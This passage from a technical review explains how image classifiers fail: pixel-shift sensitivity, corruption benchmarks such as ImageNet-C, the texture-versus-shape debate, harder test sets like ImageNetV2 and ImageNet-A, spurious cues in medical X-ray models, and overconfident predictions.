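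They also measured separately whether a shift changed the label and whether it changed the network's internal representation, the list of several hundred to a few thousand numbers from which the network computes the label. They counted the representation as noticeably changed if the picture with the most similar representation, among 1,300 others of the same class, was a different one after the shift. The table gives the share of images for which a one-pixel shift changed the label and the share for which it changed the representation. "Worst" means that at least one of the possible one-pixel shifts caused the change. ConvNeXt-T and ConvNeXt-L are a small and a large version of the same CNN, and DINOv2 is a vision transformer trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images.

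| Network | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Most similar picture, random shift | Most similar picture, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 5.5% | 13.6% | 24.0% | 53.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 3.9% | 10.2% | 16.9% | 40.8% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 2.1% | 5.7% | 13.7% | 34.4% |
| DINOv2 | 2.4% | 6.6% | 15.2% | 37.6% |

Shifman and Weiss report that a one-pixel shift can significantly change the representation of about 40% of images in leading models. That figure uses the worst shift and the stricter of the two outcomes, the similar-picture test. A random shift changed DINOv2's label for only 2.4% of images. The similar-picture test is sensitive by design, since two pictures that match almost equally well can swap places after a slight change in the numbers. Its results matter most to engineers who feed the representation into another system, such as an image search, and less to those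 who only use the label.

If a photograph has one right label and a shift changes the network's answer, at least one of the two answers is wrong, but it may be the original, so a changed label is not always a new error. ResNet-50 misclassified about 23% of the unshifted photographs and DINOv2 about 16%. One-pixel shifts therefore expose a real defect, but they account for a small part of the errors these networks make on ordinary, well-framed photographs.

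More recent papers still report sensitivity to shifts. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) tested XCiT, a family of vision transformers, with random cyclic shifts. The smallest model kept the same label for 83.7% of images and a larger one for 91.4%, while a version redesigned to avoid aliasing reached about 99%. Under the worst whole-pixel shift for each image, the smallest model's accuracy fell from 70.4% to 50.9%. These shifts could be much larger than one pixel, so the figures are not comparable with those in the table, but they show that replacing convolution with attention doesn't remove the problem. *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026) still lists single-pixel sensitivity among the unsolved weaknesses of VGG and ResNet, and proposes another design change. A guarantee against cyclic shifts doesn't fully protect a network from the shifts that occur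 with real cameras. One CNN that Shifman and Weiss tested was built to be invariant to every cyclic shift, yet the worst realistic one-pixel shift still changed its label for 2.7% of images.

### Noise, blur, weather and compression

A shifted photograph contains almost all the information of the original. Fog or a shaking camera removes some of it, so even a perfect classifier would eventually fail, and the useful measurement is how fast errors increase. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built the standard test, ImageNet-C. They applied 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet's validation photographs:

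- noise: Gaussian noise (as in low light), shot noise (from the discrete nature of light) and impulse noise (as from bit errors)
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness
- digital: changes in contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 test conditions. Researchers are asked not to train networks on these corruptions, because the test is meant to measure performance on kinds of damage that weren't in the training data.

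Hendrycks and Dietterich contrast this with an attack by means of two formulas. If f is the classifier, x an image, y its true label and c a corruption drawn from a set C, corruption robustness is an average:

E over c in C of P( f(c(x)) = y ).

Adversarial robustness instead takes the minimum over all changes δ smaller than the budget. A network can do well on the average and badly on the minimum because the average includes no changes designed for that network.

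Some corruptions are harder than others, so the benchmark divides a network's errors by AlexNet's. If E(s, c) is the error rate at severity s of corruption c, the corruption error is

CE(c) = [ E(1, c) + … + E(5, c) ] / [ the same sum for AlexNet ].

The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 values, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower is better. ResNet-50, which is three years newer, scored 76.7. Its corruption error was 57 for brightness but 89 for frosted-glass blur.

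A network's mCE can fall even if it hasn't become better at handling corruption. Suppose an old network gets 40% of clean images and 80% of foggy ones wrong, while a new one gets 20% and 64% wrong. The new network's corruption error is 64/80, or 80 on the benchmark's scale. But fog added 40 percentage points to the old network's error rate and 44 to the new one's. The benchmark's second score, relative mCE, compares these increases, and here it would be 44/40, or 110. Hendrycks and Dietterich found that from AlexNet to ResNet, mCE fell because the networks had become more accurate in general, while relative mCE rose slightly, which suggests that they had become slightly worse at withstanding corruption.

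A companion test, ImageNet-P, measures whether a network's predicted label stays the same while a picture changes gradually, for example as it slides sideways one pixel at a time over 30 frames. Its main score is based on the probability that the label changes between neighbouring frames. Networks rank differently on the two tests, so resistance to heavy damage and stability under slight changes are distinct properties.

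### How current networks do on degraded images

The best scores on ImageNet-C have improved a great deal since 2019. *DINOv3* (2025) reports a corruption error of 19.6 for DINOv3, a vision transformer with seven billion parameters, against 24.1 for DINOv2. Two other large transformers, PE and SigLIP 2, scored 22.7 and 30.0. These models were trained on enormous image collections and used larger input images than ResNet-50, so the improvement can't be attributed to any single change. Accuracy on clean ImageNet photographs doesn't reliably predict corruption error. SigLIP 2 was slightly more accurate than DINOv3 on clean photographs, at 89.1% against 88.4%, but its corruption error was about 50% higher.

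Recent comparisons of CNNs also show that accuracy on clean images can fail to reveal large differences in performance on corrupted ones. *uTHCD-C* (2026) tested nine networks on corrupted images of handwritten Tamil characters, scoring them relative to a version of the CNN VGG16. ConvNeXt had the lowest corruption error at 0.75, ahead of the transformer Swin at 0.83. ShuffleNet and MnasNet, two small CNNs, scored 1.55 and 1.85, although both were more than 97% accurate on clean characters.

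Errors also tend to increase faster as conditions get worse. *CNS-Bench* (2025) used generated images in which a disturbance grows in small steps. The smallest ConvNeXt's accuracy fell only from 92% to 91% by a scale value of 1, but to 77% by 2.5. A test under mild conditions would have missed most of that decline. The largest ConvNeXt fell to 80%, so extra size helped only a little.

Low scores on ImageNet-C are hard to interpret at the highest severity level. *SwordBench* (2026), which reuses the dataset for a different purpose, leaves out this fifth level because the damage often hides the object. If a person can't recognise the object either, a wrong label is weak evidence of how networks differ from people. ImageNet-C is also limited to 15 corruptions, and a training method may happen to suit those and not others. Researchers have therefore added new sets. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026)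 tests on two of them, one with 10 further corruptions and another with 12 that take account of the scene's three-dimensional layout.

### A cat with the skin of an elephant

Shifting or corrupting an image can show that a network's answer is fragile, but it doesn't show which features of the picture the answer depends on. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this with images that had the shape of one object and the texture of another, so that either object was a defensible answer. They made the images with style transfer, a technique that redraws one picture with the surface patterns of another. In their best-known example, ResNet-50 classified a cat with elephant skin as an Indian elephant with a probability of 63.9%.

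The researchers had first tested black silhouettes and outline drawings. Networks did much worse than people on both, but they may have failed because the pictures were unlike the photographs they knew. The researchers designed the conflict images to avoid this problem by keeping more of the statistics of natural photographs. They made 1,280 of them from 160 objects and 48 textures, all of which four CNNs had classified correctly when shown separately. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and chose one of 16 categories.

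The score, called shape bias, is

shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Among answers that matched either an image's shape or its texture, people chose the shape 95.9% of the time, AlexNet 42.9%, GoogLeNet 31.2%, ResNet-50 22.1% and VGG-16 17.2%. Many answers matched neither and were excluded. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019) later tested ResNet-50, which gave the shape's label for 11.7% of the images and the texture's label for 48.4%. Its shape bias was therefore 19.5%, but it gave neither label for about 40% of the images.

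Geirhos and colleagues also showed that a network can do well on ImageNet using only small patches of each image. BagNet-9, a modified ResNet-50 in which each feature covers no more than 9 × 9 pixels, had the right class among its top five predictions for 70.0% of photographs, compared with 92.9% for the unrestricted network. The team then repainted the training photographs in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the class. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on these images reached a shape bias of 81%. The same design could therefore learn to rely on either texture or shape, which suggested that the training images caused the preference for texture.

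### Where the preference for texture comes from

Hermann and colleagues tested that explanation by varying one part of training at a time. They first tested whether shape is harder for CNNs to learn than texture. They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 on large letters made up of small copies of another letter, to name either the large letter or the small ones. Both networks learned to name the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, so convolution doesn't prevent a network from using shape.

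Random cropping was part of the cause. Standard training shows the network a random piece of each photograph, sometimes as little as 8% of its area. Such a crop often loses the object's outline but keeps its surface. Training on centre crops instead raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 19.5% to 28.4%, and also raised it in the three other CNNs tested. Changing the colours, blurring the images and adding noise during training made surface detail less reliable and increased shape bias further. Combining these changes with less severe cropping and longer training brought ResNet-50's shape bias to 62.2%, although its ImageNet accuracy fell from 76.6% to 71.1%.

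A network that replaced every convolution with attention, the operation on which transformers rely, had a shape bias of 20.2%, close to the 23.2% of a matching CNN. Texture-biased networks still retained information about shape. Hermann and colleagues froze AlexNet and trained a simple classifier on the output of its last convolutional layer. The classifier could identify the shape in 77.9% of conflict images and the texture in 65.6%, where guessing would give about 6%. AlexNet's final layers gave the shape information too little weight.

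### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, argued that the conflict test biases networks' answers towards texture and people's towards shape. Style transfer copies pieces of outline and colour along with texture. It also spreads the texture over both the object and the background, so a network that averages over the whole image receives more of it. The people in the experiment picked their answers by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have steered them towards shape.

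They instead weakened one cue in an ordinary photograph and measured the remaining accuracy. To disturb the overall layout of an object (global shape), they cut the image into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. Shuffling a 6 × 6 grid also broke up the contours of the object's parts (local shape). They weakened texture with a bilateral filter, which smooths surfaces but preserves strong edges, and removed colour by converting the image to greyscale. Twenty people and a range of networks classified 800 photographs from 16 categories. The table gives accuracy after each change as a share of the original accuracy.

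| | Global shape disturbed | Local shape disturbed | Texture weakened | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| ConvNeXt | 94% | 61% | 91% | 96% |
| Vision transformer (ViT) | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |
| CLIP (transformer trained on images and captions) | 96% | 76% | 95% | 98% |

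Local shape mattered most in every row. ResNet-50 with basic training lost nearly three-quarters of its accuracy on the finely shuffled images, but only a fifth on the smoothed ones. Modern training with the same architecture more than halved the loss on shuffled images relative to people. Burgert and colleagues also found that the important cue depends on the subject of the images. In satellite and aerial photographs, where many classes are kinds of ground cover, weakening texture reduced accuracy much more. In several medical datasets, colour mattered most.

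### Why the two designs disagree

The conflict test measures preference, meaning which cue a network follows when two cues point to different answers. Reliance is how much the network's accuracy depends on a cue when all the cues agree, and the suppression test measures this. A network can strongly prefer texture and still rely heavily on shape.

Suppose a network adds up evidence for each class, with 5 points from texture and 4 from local shape. For a cat-shaped object with elephant skin, "elephant" always beats "cat" by 5 to 4, so the network's shape bias is zero. For an ordinary cat, "cat" scores 9 and the best rival class scores 6. If shuffling the image destroys all the shape evidence, the score for "cat" falls to 5 and the network gets the image wrong. If smoothing removes only half of the texture evidence, the score falls to 6.5 and the network is still right. The same network therefore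 looks entirely dependent on texture when the two cues conflict, but dependent on shape when each cue is weakened separately.

The example also shows why the strength of each change matters. Burgert and colleagues found that fine shuffling left about 15 to 20% of the shape measures intact, while the bilateral filter left about half of the texture measures. Removing more of one cue than the other could reduce accuracy by different amounts even in a network that used both cues equally.

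Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, tried to match the doses. They described every image by a fixed set of measurements that involve no neural network, then calculated how well these separated the 16 categories. If J is the spread between categories divided by the spread within them, the damage done by a change is

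damage = 1 − J(changed images) / J(clean images).

They weakened texture with Gaussian blur and disturbed shape by warping the image on a grid, each at many strengths, and compared results at equal damage. All five CNNs lost more accuracy from blur than from warping, the opposite of what Burgert and colleagues found. The hypothetical network would likewise do slightly worse after losing half of the texture cue, with 6.5 points left, than after losing half of the shape cue, with 7 left.

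This doesn't settle the dispute in favour of texture, because Jiang and colleagues changed how they altered the images as well as how much. Gaussian blur softens edges along with surfaces. In their measurements, it cut the agreement between the original and blurred edges to 57%, so some of the lost accuracy may reflect lost local shape. Grid warping bends contours but, unlike shuffling, keeps neighbouring parts together. Both results are consistent with a network that depends on fine local detail, and the dispute is over whether to call that detail texture or shape. Jiang and colleagues accept that their conclusion holds only for the changes, models and images they used.

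Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, instead examined the quality of the conflict images by asking 88 people to identify the cues. Agreement about the textures was poor, at 0.29 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They also objected that a network that recognises 8% of shapes and 2% of textures gets the same shape-bias score as one that recognises 80% and 20%. And because the test considers only a short list of categories, it can credit a network with an answer that was not its first choice.

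Their replacement shows shape and texture in separate images, drawn from categories that people recognise easily by one or the other. Each image adds 1/r to a network's score, where r is the rank of the right class among all the network's answers, so a right class in second place earns half a point. ResNet-50's texture preference was 0.49 on this test, almost exactly balanced, compared with 0.77 on the original images. The new figure corrects the claim that the network recognises textures much better than shapes. It doesn't correct the claim that the network follows texture when the two cues conflict, because separate images can't test that.

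When style transfer sets texture against shape, CNNs with standard ImageNet training choose texture far more often than people do, and Hermann and colleagues replicated this with their own networks. The evidence is against the broader claims, which people have drawn from this result, that convolution itself causes the preference and that CNNs make little use of shape. A shape bias of 22% also doesn't mean that texture decides 78% of ordinary classifications, because both cues usually support the same answer in ordinary images. The finding that CNNs and people differ in their sensitivity to local detail has held up better than either label for the difference. Breaking an image into 36 pieces reduced people's accuracy by a quarter and the basic ResNet-50's by almost three-quarters.

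### From a controlled change to errors in use

A controlled experiment gives the error rate under a condition, while the error rate in use also depends on how common each condition is:

error in use = Σ P(c) · error(c),

where P(c) is the share of images taken under condition c. ImageNet-C gives all 15 corruptions equal weight, which is unlikely to match any real camera. Goodfellow's threshold for attacked images works in the same way for foggy ones. If network B makes 2 percentage points more errors than network A on clear images and 30 points fewer on foggy ones, B is the better choice only if more than 2/32, or about 6%, of the images are foggy. An indoor camera will never reach that share, and one on a mountain road might. Unlike the share of attacked images, the share of foggy ones is easy to estimate, because an operator can count foggy days in the camera's records.

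Adding up the results of separate tests also assumes that the conditions don't interact. A camera on a moving car at dusk produces blur, noise and low contrast together, and the combined error rate may be much higher than any of the separate tests suggests. Artificial fog may also differ from real fog in ways that affect a network's predictions. Hermann and colleagues caution that networks robust to simple corruptions may not be robust to natural changes in images. Texture and shape conflict outside the laboratory too, as in a marble statue of a dog or a car covered in snow, but we can't estimate how often from 1,280 synthetic pictures.

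Controlled experiments are better at predicting where errors will cluster. Azulay and Weiss's findings imply that a system shown small, off-centre objects will change its output between nearly identical video frames more often than one shown close-ups. An engineer could check this on a day's footage without labelling any images.

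## Errors observed on new photographs and in working systems

The most direct way to estimate how often a network errs in use is to test it on new, unaltered photographs, where every error is natural. But new photographs differ from old ones in many ways at once, so researchers can't tell from a fall in accuracy alone what caused it. They have had to work out how much of each fall comes from the network and how much from the way they chose and labelled the photographs.

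### A second test set for ImageNet

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, repeated the collection of ImageNet's test images as closely as they could. Like ImageNet's makers, they took photographs from Flickr, using a similar range of upload dates. They then paid workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, to pick out the pictures that showed a given class. The share of workers who pick an image is its selection frequency, a rough measure of how easily people recognise the object. The team chose ten new images per class, matching the selection frequencies of the originals, to make ImageNetV2, a set of 10,000 photographs.

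Networks developed over a decade lost roughly 11 to 14 percentage points of accuracy on new photographs. ResNet-152 fell from 78.3% to 67.0%, and AlexNet from 56.5% to 44.0%. Chance could account for about one point either way.

One possible explanation was that researchers had spent years tuning their networks to the same test images. In that case, newer networks should have gained less on fresh images than on the old ones. They gained slightly more:

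new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2 points.

By this formula, a network that improves from 70% to 80% on the old images improves from 57.5% to 68.6% on the new ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were harder. They supported this with two more test sets from the same pool of correctly labelled candidates. On one, which required a selection frequency of at least 0.7, the average drop shrank to 3.2 points. On the other, which used the most frequently selected images in each class, accuracy rose by 2.1 points. Changing how the pictures were chosen therefore moved accuracy by 14 points, about the gap between the best and worst CNNs since AlexNet.

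Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, found that the matching itself had gone wrong. Recht's team had estimated each selection frequency from about ten workers, so luck played a part. Flickr returns many unclear pictures, while ImageNet's makers had already filtered theirs. A Flickr picture that eight out of ten workers select is therefore more likely to be an unclear picture with a lucky score than an ImageNet picture with the same score is. In the simplified model that Engstrom and colleagues use, the share of the new test set that has the intended difficulty is

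n / (n + α + β),

where n is the number of workers per image, and α and β describe the spread of selection frequencies on Flickr. The rest is no easier than an unfiltered Flickr search. With n = 10 and α = β = 2, the unfiltered share is 4/14, or 29%.

When 40 workers viewed each image, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for ImageNetV2. Correcting for the bias left 3.6 points of the 11.7-point accuracy drop unexplained, with a margin of 1.5 points. Most of the drop therefore reflects pictures that people also find less clear, so ImageNetV2 is weak evidence that networks fail on new images of equal difficulty. The errors still matter, because a camera in use will also take unclear pictures.

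### Household objects in unusual positions

People who share photographs online tend to show objects in their usual positions and surroundings. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) removed these regularities by commissioning new pictures. Workers chose an object they had at home from a short list, and a phone app randomly assigned one of four rooms to put it in, one of 50 rotations and one of three camera angles. The app didn't show an example of the object, because that might have steered workers towards typical ones. The team received 95,824 images and kept 50,000, rejecting some because workers who didn't have the object had photographed a screen instead.

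ObjectNet has 313 classes, of which 113 also appear in ImageNet. On those 113, six networks from AlexNet onwards scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower than on ImageNet's pictures. Training on some of the ObjectNet images helped only a little, so the unfamiliar style of photograph doesn't fully explain the drop.

Some of the drop comes from clutter. Borji (2020), in *A reanalysis and correction to ObjectNet*, objected that the networks had to name one object in a scene containing many. He drew a box around the labelled object in each of 18,574 images and tested networks on the contents of the box. Accuracy on bananas rose from 26.9% for the whole scene to 70.3% for the box. Overall accuracy was about 10 points higher than Barbu and colleagues had reported. Borji estimated that even a gain of 30 points, the most he thought plausible, would leave a gap of at least 15. He also found some wrong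 labels and some objects that people could hardly recognise, but he agreed that the networks did badly.

### Photographs chosen because a network got them wrong

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) deliberately collected hard photographs rather than typical ones. They downloaded photographs for 200 ImageNet classes and ran two versions of ResNet-50 on ten crops of each. If either network got any crop right, or gave the true class a probability above 15%, they deleted the photograph. They then limited how often any one confusion could appear and checked the remaining photographs by hand. For dragonflies, they began with 81,413 photographs. The filter left 8,925, the limit on repeated confusions left 1,452, and they picked 80 of those. The full dataset, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 images.

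A freshly trained ResNet-50 classified 2.17% of the photographs in ImageNet-A correctly, although ordinary classifiers get at least 90% right on standard photographs of the same classes. "Natural Adversarial Examples", the paper that introduced ImageNet-A, estimated that people would get about 90% of it right.

The 2.17% does not estimate how often ResNet-50 fails, because the filter had discarded 89% of the dragonflies. The selection also distorts comparisons between networks. Suppose networks A and B each misclassify 20 images in 100, and they share 10 of those errors. On a test set made only of A's errors, A scores 0% and B scores 50%, although the two are equally accurate on the original 100.

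Networks that played no part in filtering ImageNet-A also failed on it, which is the stronger evidence from this dataset. DenseNet-121, a CNN with a different design, scored around 2%, and ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. The best CNN reached 22.4%, and a vision transformer, DeiT-base, reached 28.2%. If their errors had been unrelated to ResNet-50's, all of them would have scored close to their usual 90%.

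### How current networks do on the same sets

Large transformers have since closed most of these gaps. *DINOv3* compares several of them by keeping each network fixed and training only a final linear classifier on ImageNet. The table gives the percentage of images each one classified correctly.

| Network | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 87.3 | 79.5 | 66.4 | 81.7 |
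| DINOv3 | 88.4 | 81.4 | 79.0 | 86.9 |
| SigLIP 2 | 89.1 | 81.6 | 78.6 | 84.6 |
| PE | 89.3 | 81.6 | 80.2 | 89.0 |

Most CNNs of 2019 scored below 10% on ImageNet-A, but PE now scores about as well on it as on ImageNet. Accuracy still drops by 7 to 8 points on ImageNetV2. Models with similar accuracy on ImageNet can also still differ widely on other test sets. DINOv3 beats DINOv2 by 1.1 points on ImageNet and by 12.6 on ObjectNet.

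All four networks in the table are transformers trained on enormous image collections, so the results don't show how much CNNs trained on ImageNet alone have improved. Those collections also come largely from the web, as do the pictures in ImageNetV2 and ImageNet-A, so they may include some of the test images. Every ObjectNet image has a one-pixel red border so that others can find copies in a training set.

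### Errors that gather around one feature

A network can have high overall accuracy and still nearly always fail on a particular group of images. *Understanding Failures of Deep Networks via Robust Feature Extraction* (Singla, Nushi and colleagues, 2020) gives two commercial examples from earlier research. One system for reading emotions from faces failed systematically on young children, and several systems for classifying gender made far more errors on women with darker skin. Researchers found both groups by labelling people's characteristics by hand, which is slow and works only if somebody suspects the right characteristic.

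Singla and colleagues automated the search. They passed each image through an adversarially trained ResNet-50, whose inner features are easier for people to interpret than an ordinary network's. For each class, they picked the 20 features that carried the most information about whether the network under study had made an error. They then used a decision tree to find the feature and threshold that best separated errors from correct answers. People named the feature by looking at the images that activated it most strongly. The table shows four of the groups found for an ordinary ResNet-50.

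| Class | Feature that is weak or missing | Error rate, whole class | Error rate, this group | Share of the class's errors in this group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monastery | greenery | 38.6% | 63.5% | 35.4% |
| Tiger cat | close-up of the face | 49.7% | 87.5% | 44.6% |
| Hog | pinkish animal | 33.2% | 68.4% | 78.4% |
| Baseball | stitching | 10.7% | 30.3% | 97.1% |

For monasteries, the published increase of 24.84 percentage points is the difference between the error rate of the low-greenery group and that of the whole class, which includes the group. The other figures in the row allow a comparison with the remaining monasteries. About 22% of the monastery images fall in the low-greenery group, and the network gets about 32% of the others wrong, so the gap in error rate between monasteries with little greenery and the rest is also about 32 points.

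Baseballs are the most extreme case. Nearly all of the errors occur on about a third of the baseball images, and the error rate on the others is about 0.5%. Nguyen and colleagues had found that red stitching on white could make AlexNet report a baseball where there was none. Stitching is a real property of baseballs, whereas greenery has nothing to do with whether a building is a monastery. But a network that depends too heavily on stitching will miss a ball photographed from a side where the stitching doesn't show.

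In 59.6% of the 1,000 classes, a single feature was enough to find a group of images that had an error rate at least 10 percentage points above the class's and contained more than a fifth of the class's errors. The analysis used ImageNet's training images because the validation set has only 50 per class, so error rates on new photographs will differ. The method also finds only correlations. Monasteries without greenery may be harder to classify for some other reason, such as being photographed indoors, and an engineer would have to add or remove the greenery to find out.

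Hendrycks and colleagues noticed similar cues in ImageNet-A, where networks associated snow with shovels, feeders with hummingbirds and wood with nails. The predicted class also changed erratically across successive frames of one swimming alligator. Zhang, Wang and Zhu (2018), in *Examining CNN Representations with Respect to Dataset Bias*, tested a CNN that judged whether a person in a photograph was wearing lipstick. Covering the mouth, or pasting in a different one, hardly changed the score, so the CNN must have relied on other parts of the face. Zhang and colleagues point out that ordinary testing can't expose such a flaw if the test images contain the same correlation as the training images.

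Newer methods describe failure groups in words. *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, 2025) uses CLIP, which represents images and captions as points in the same space. The researchers learned a simple mapping from the inner representation of a ResNet-18 to CLIP's space. Then, for every pair of 18 concepts, such as "metallic" and "ears", they measured which concept each image lay closer to. A truck should be closer to "metallic" than to "ears". Comparing correctly classified trucks with misclassified ones shows which of these relations no longer hold when the network errs.

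The same mapping helps to show which part of the network caused an error. If CLIP can still name the object from the ResNet's representation, the convolutional layers probably represented the object correctly and the final classifier made the mistake. Hu and colleagues attributed about 60% of ordinary errors to the final classifier, but only about 10% of adversarial ones. This agrees with Hermann and colleagues' finding that AlexNet's final layers underused the shape information they received. However, Hu and colleagues studied one network with ten classes, and the diagnosis depends on CLIP being right.

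### Different networks, the same mistakes

If networks err on the same images, a second network is a poor safeguard against the errors of the first. Two accurate networks will agree on most images anyway, so a measure of shared errors has to discount the agreement that their accuracy alone would produce. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann proposed such a measure in 2020 and called it error consistency. If the two have accuracies p and q and make their errors independently, the share of images on which both are right or both are wrong will be

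expected agreement = p·q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

Error consistency, written κ, is then

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

It is 0 if the errors overlap only as much as chance predicts, and 1 if both err on exactly the same images.

Suppose two networks each classify 80 of 100 images correctly. If their errors are independent, their expected agreement is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. If they instead share 15 of their 20 errors, both are right on 75 images and both are wrong on 15, so the observed agreement is 0.90. Error consistency (κ) is then (0.90 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68), or 0.69. Suppose a person also gets 80 images right but shares only 5 errors with the first network. Their observed agreement is 0.70 and κ is 0.06. Although all three are equally accurate, the person is right on 15 of the 20 images the first network gets wrong, while the second network is right on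 only 5 of them.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann similarly found that, on real data, CNNs of quite different designs made strikingly consistent errors. People's errors were also consistent with one another, but the consistency between CNNs and people was little above chance. Their measure ignores which wrong answer each one gives, so two networks that call the same fox "cat" and "dog" count as agreeing, although a system that compares labels could still catch that error. Recht and colleagues also noted that CNNs shared many errors on CIFAR-10.

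Since then, accuracy has changed more than the pattern of errors has. On the heavily distorted images of *LAION-C* (2025), the best networks match or slightly beat people, while older ResNets are far behind.

 

Networks' resemblance to people has not caught up to the same degree. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) compared people's judgements of 1,008 generated images with those of 17 leading networks designed to resist attack, including both CNNs and transformers. The networks agreed with people on 60.7% to 73.2% of the images, while people's own inconsistency limited possible agreement to about 86 to 88%. More robust networks did not agree with people more often. These figures are raw agreement, so they aren't comparable with κ.

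### Hospital cues and a school camera

Some of the clearest cases of networks relying on a misleading cue come from hospitals. In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained CNNs to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. Pneumonia appeared in 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York, but in only about 1% of those from the National Institutes of Health. A CNN could tell which of the two an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time, so it could use the source to help predict pneumonia.

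Knowing only which hospital an X-ray came from is almost enough to score well at detecting pneumonia. On the pooled X-rays, ranking every Mount Sinai image as more likely to show pneumonia than every image from the other source would give an AUROC of about 0.86. The CNN trained on the pooled data reached 0.93 on new X-rays from the same two sources, but only about 0.82 at a third hospital system. Zech and colleagues could not tell exactly how much the network relied on the hospital, but its score on the familiar sources clearly overstated how well it would detect pneumonia elsewhere.

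In 2021, Alex DeGrave and colleagues found the same problem in networks that detected COVID-19. Developers had often taken X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of uninfected patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the diagnosis. Networks that DeGrave's team trained on such data had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out images from the same collections, but below 0.8 on images from elsewhere. The networks responded to the lungs, but also to text markers at the edge of the X-ray and to the position of the patient's shoulders.

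Failures in deployed systems are harder to analyse because outsiders rarely have the network or its training images. In October 2025 a gun-detection system from Omnilert flagged a student's empty crisp packet as a possible firearm at Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. School safety staff reviewed the alert and cancelled it, but the principal reported it to the school's police officer, and armed police handcuffed the student. The incident shows that a human check on a doubtful prediction helps only if the result reaches everyone who might act on it. One incident isn't enough to establish whether the error was systematic or whether convolution contributed to it.

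### Wrong answers with high confidence

Errors like these would be easier to notice if networks gave them low probabilities. Researchers compare probabilities with results by sorting predictions into bins of similar confidence. The expected calibration error is

ECE = Σ (share of predictions in bin) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|.

Suppose a network makes 1,000 predictions. Its confidence averages 95% on 600 of them, and 90% of these are right. Its confidence averages 70% on the other 400, and 60% of these are right. The calibration error is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7 percentage points.

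Chuan Guo and colleagues measured calibration in 2017 and found that the deeper, more accurate CNNs of the time were badly overconfident. For a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, the calibration error was about 16.5 percentage points. Dividing all the logits by one constant, chosen on held-out images, reduced it to little more than 1 point without changing any predicted label. In 2021, however, Matthias Minderer and colleagues found that some of the most accurate newer networks, including vision transformers, were also among the best calibrated.

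Good calibration on familiar images doesn't guarantee sensible confidence on unfamiliar ones. Matthias Hein and colleagues proved in 2019 that a very common kind of network becomes almost certain about inputs far enough from its training data. The result covers networks made of weighted sums and the step that replaces negative numbers with zero. Such a network divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and within each region its logits change along straight lines. Multiply an input x by a growing number α, and the input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on,

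logits(αx) = α·Vx + a,

where the matrix V and the vector a are fixed for that region. The gaps between logits grow in proportion to α, apart from special cases, and the softmax turns a growing gap into a probability close to 1. With two classes, a gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 10 gives 99.995%.

No camera can produce such inputs, because pixel values have a maximum. The theorem therefore doesn't explain errors on ordinary photographs, but it does show that confidence need not fall as an input becomes more unusual.

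Hendrycks and colleagues collected real photographs that cause the same problem. Their ImageNet-O dataset contains 2,000 pictures of things outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, each of which ResNet-50 had assigned to one of those classes with high confidence. They mixed these with ordinary test images and ranked all the images by maximum softmax probability to see whether models were less confident about the unknown objects. They scored the ranking by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is larger when the unknown objects rank first. Random ranking scores about 16.7%, the share of unknown objects in the mixture. ResNet-50 scored 16.2% and ResNet-152 scored 18.0%. The selection again biases the test against ResNet-50, but DeiT-base, which wasn't used to select the images, reached only 24.8%.

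### When the network is right and the label is wrong

Some answers counted as errors are correct. ImageNet gives each photograph one label, although many show several things, so a network that answers "wing" for a picture labelled "airliner" is marked wrong. By the usual count, a ResNet-101 misclassifies 22.7% of the validation images. The error rate falls to 9.5% if an answer also counts as correct when at least four out of five people accept it as relevant to the picture. That figure is probably too low. People reviewed only the answers already marked wrong, so the error rate could only fall, and accepting a label as relevant is easier than choosing it from a thousand.

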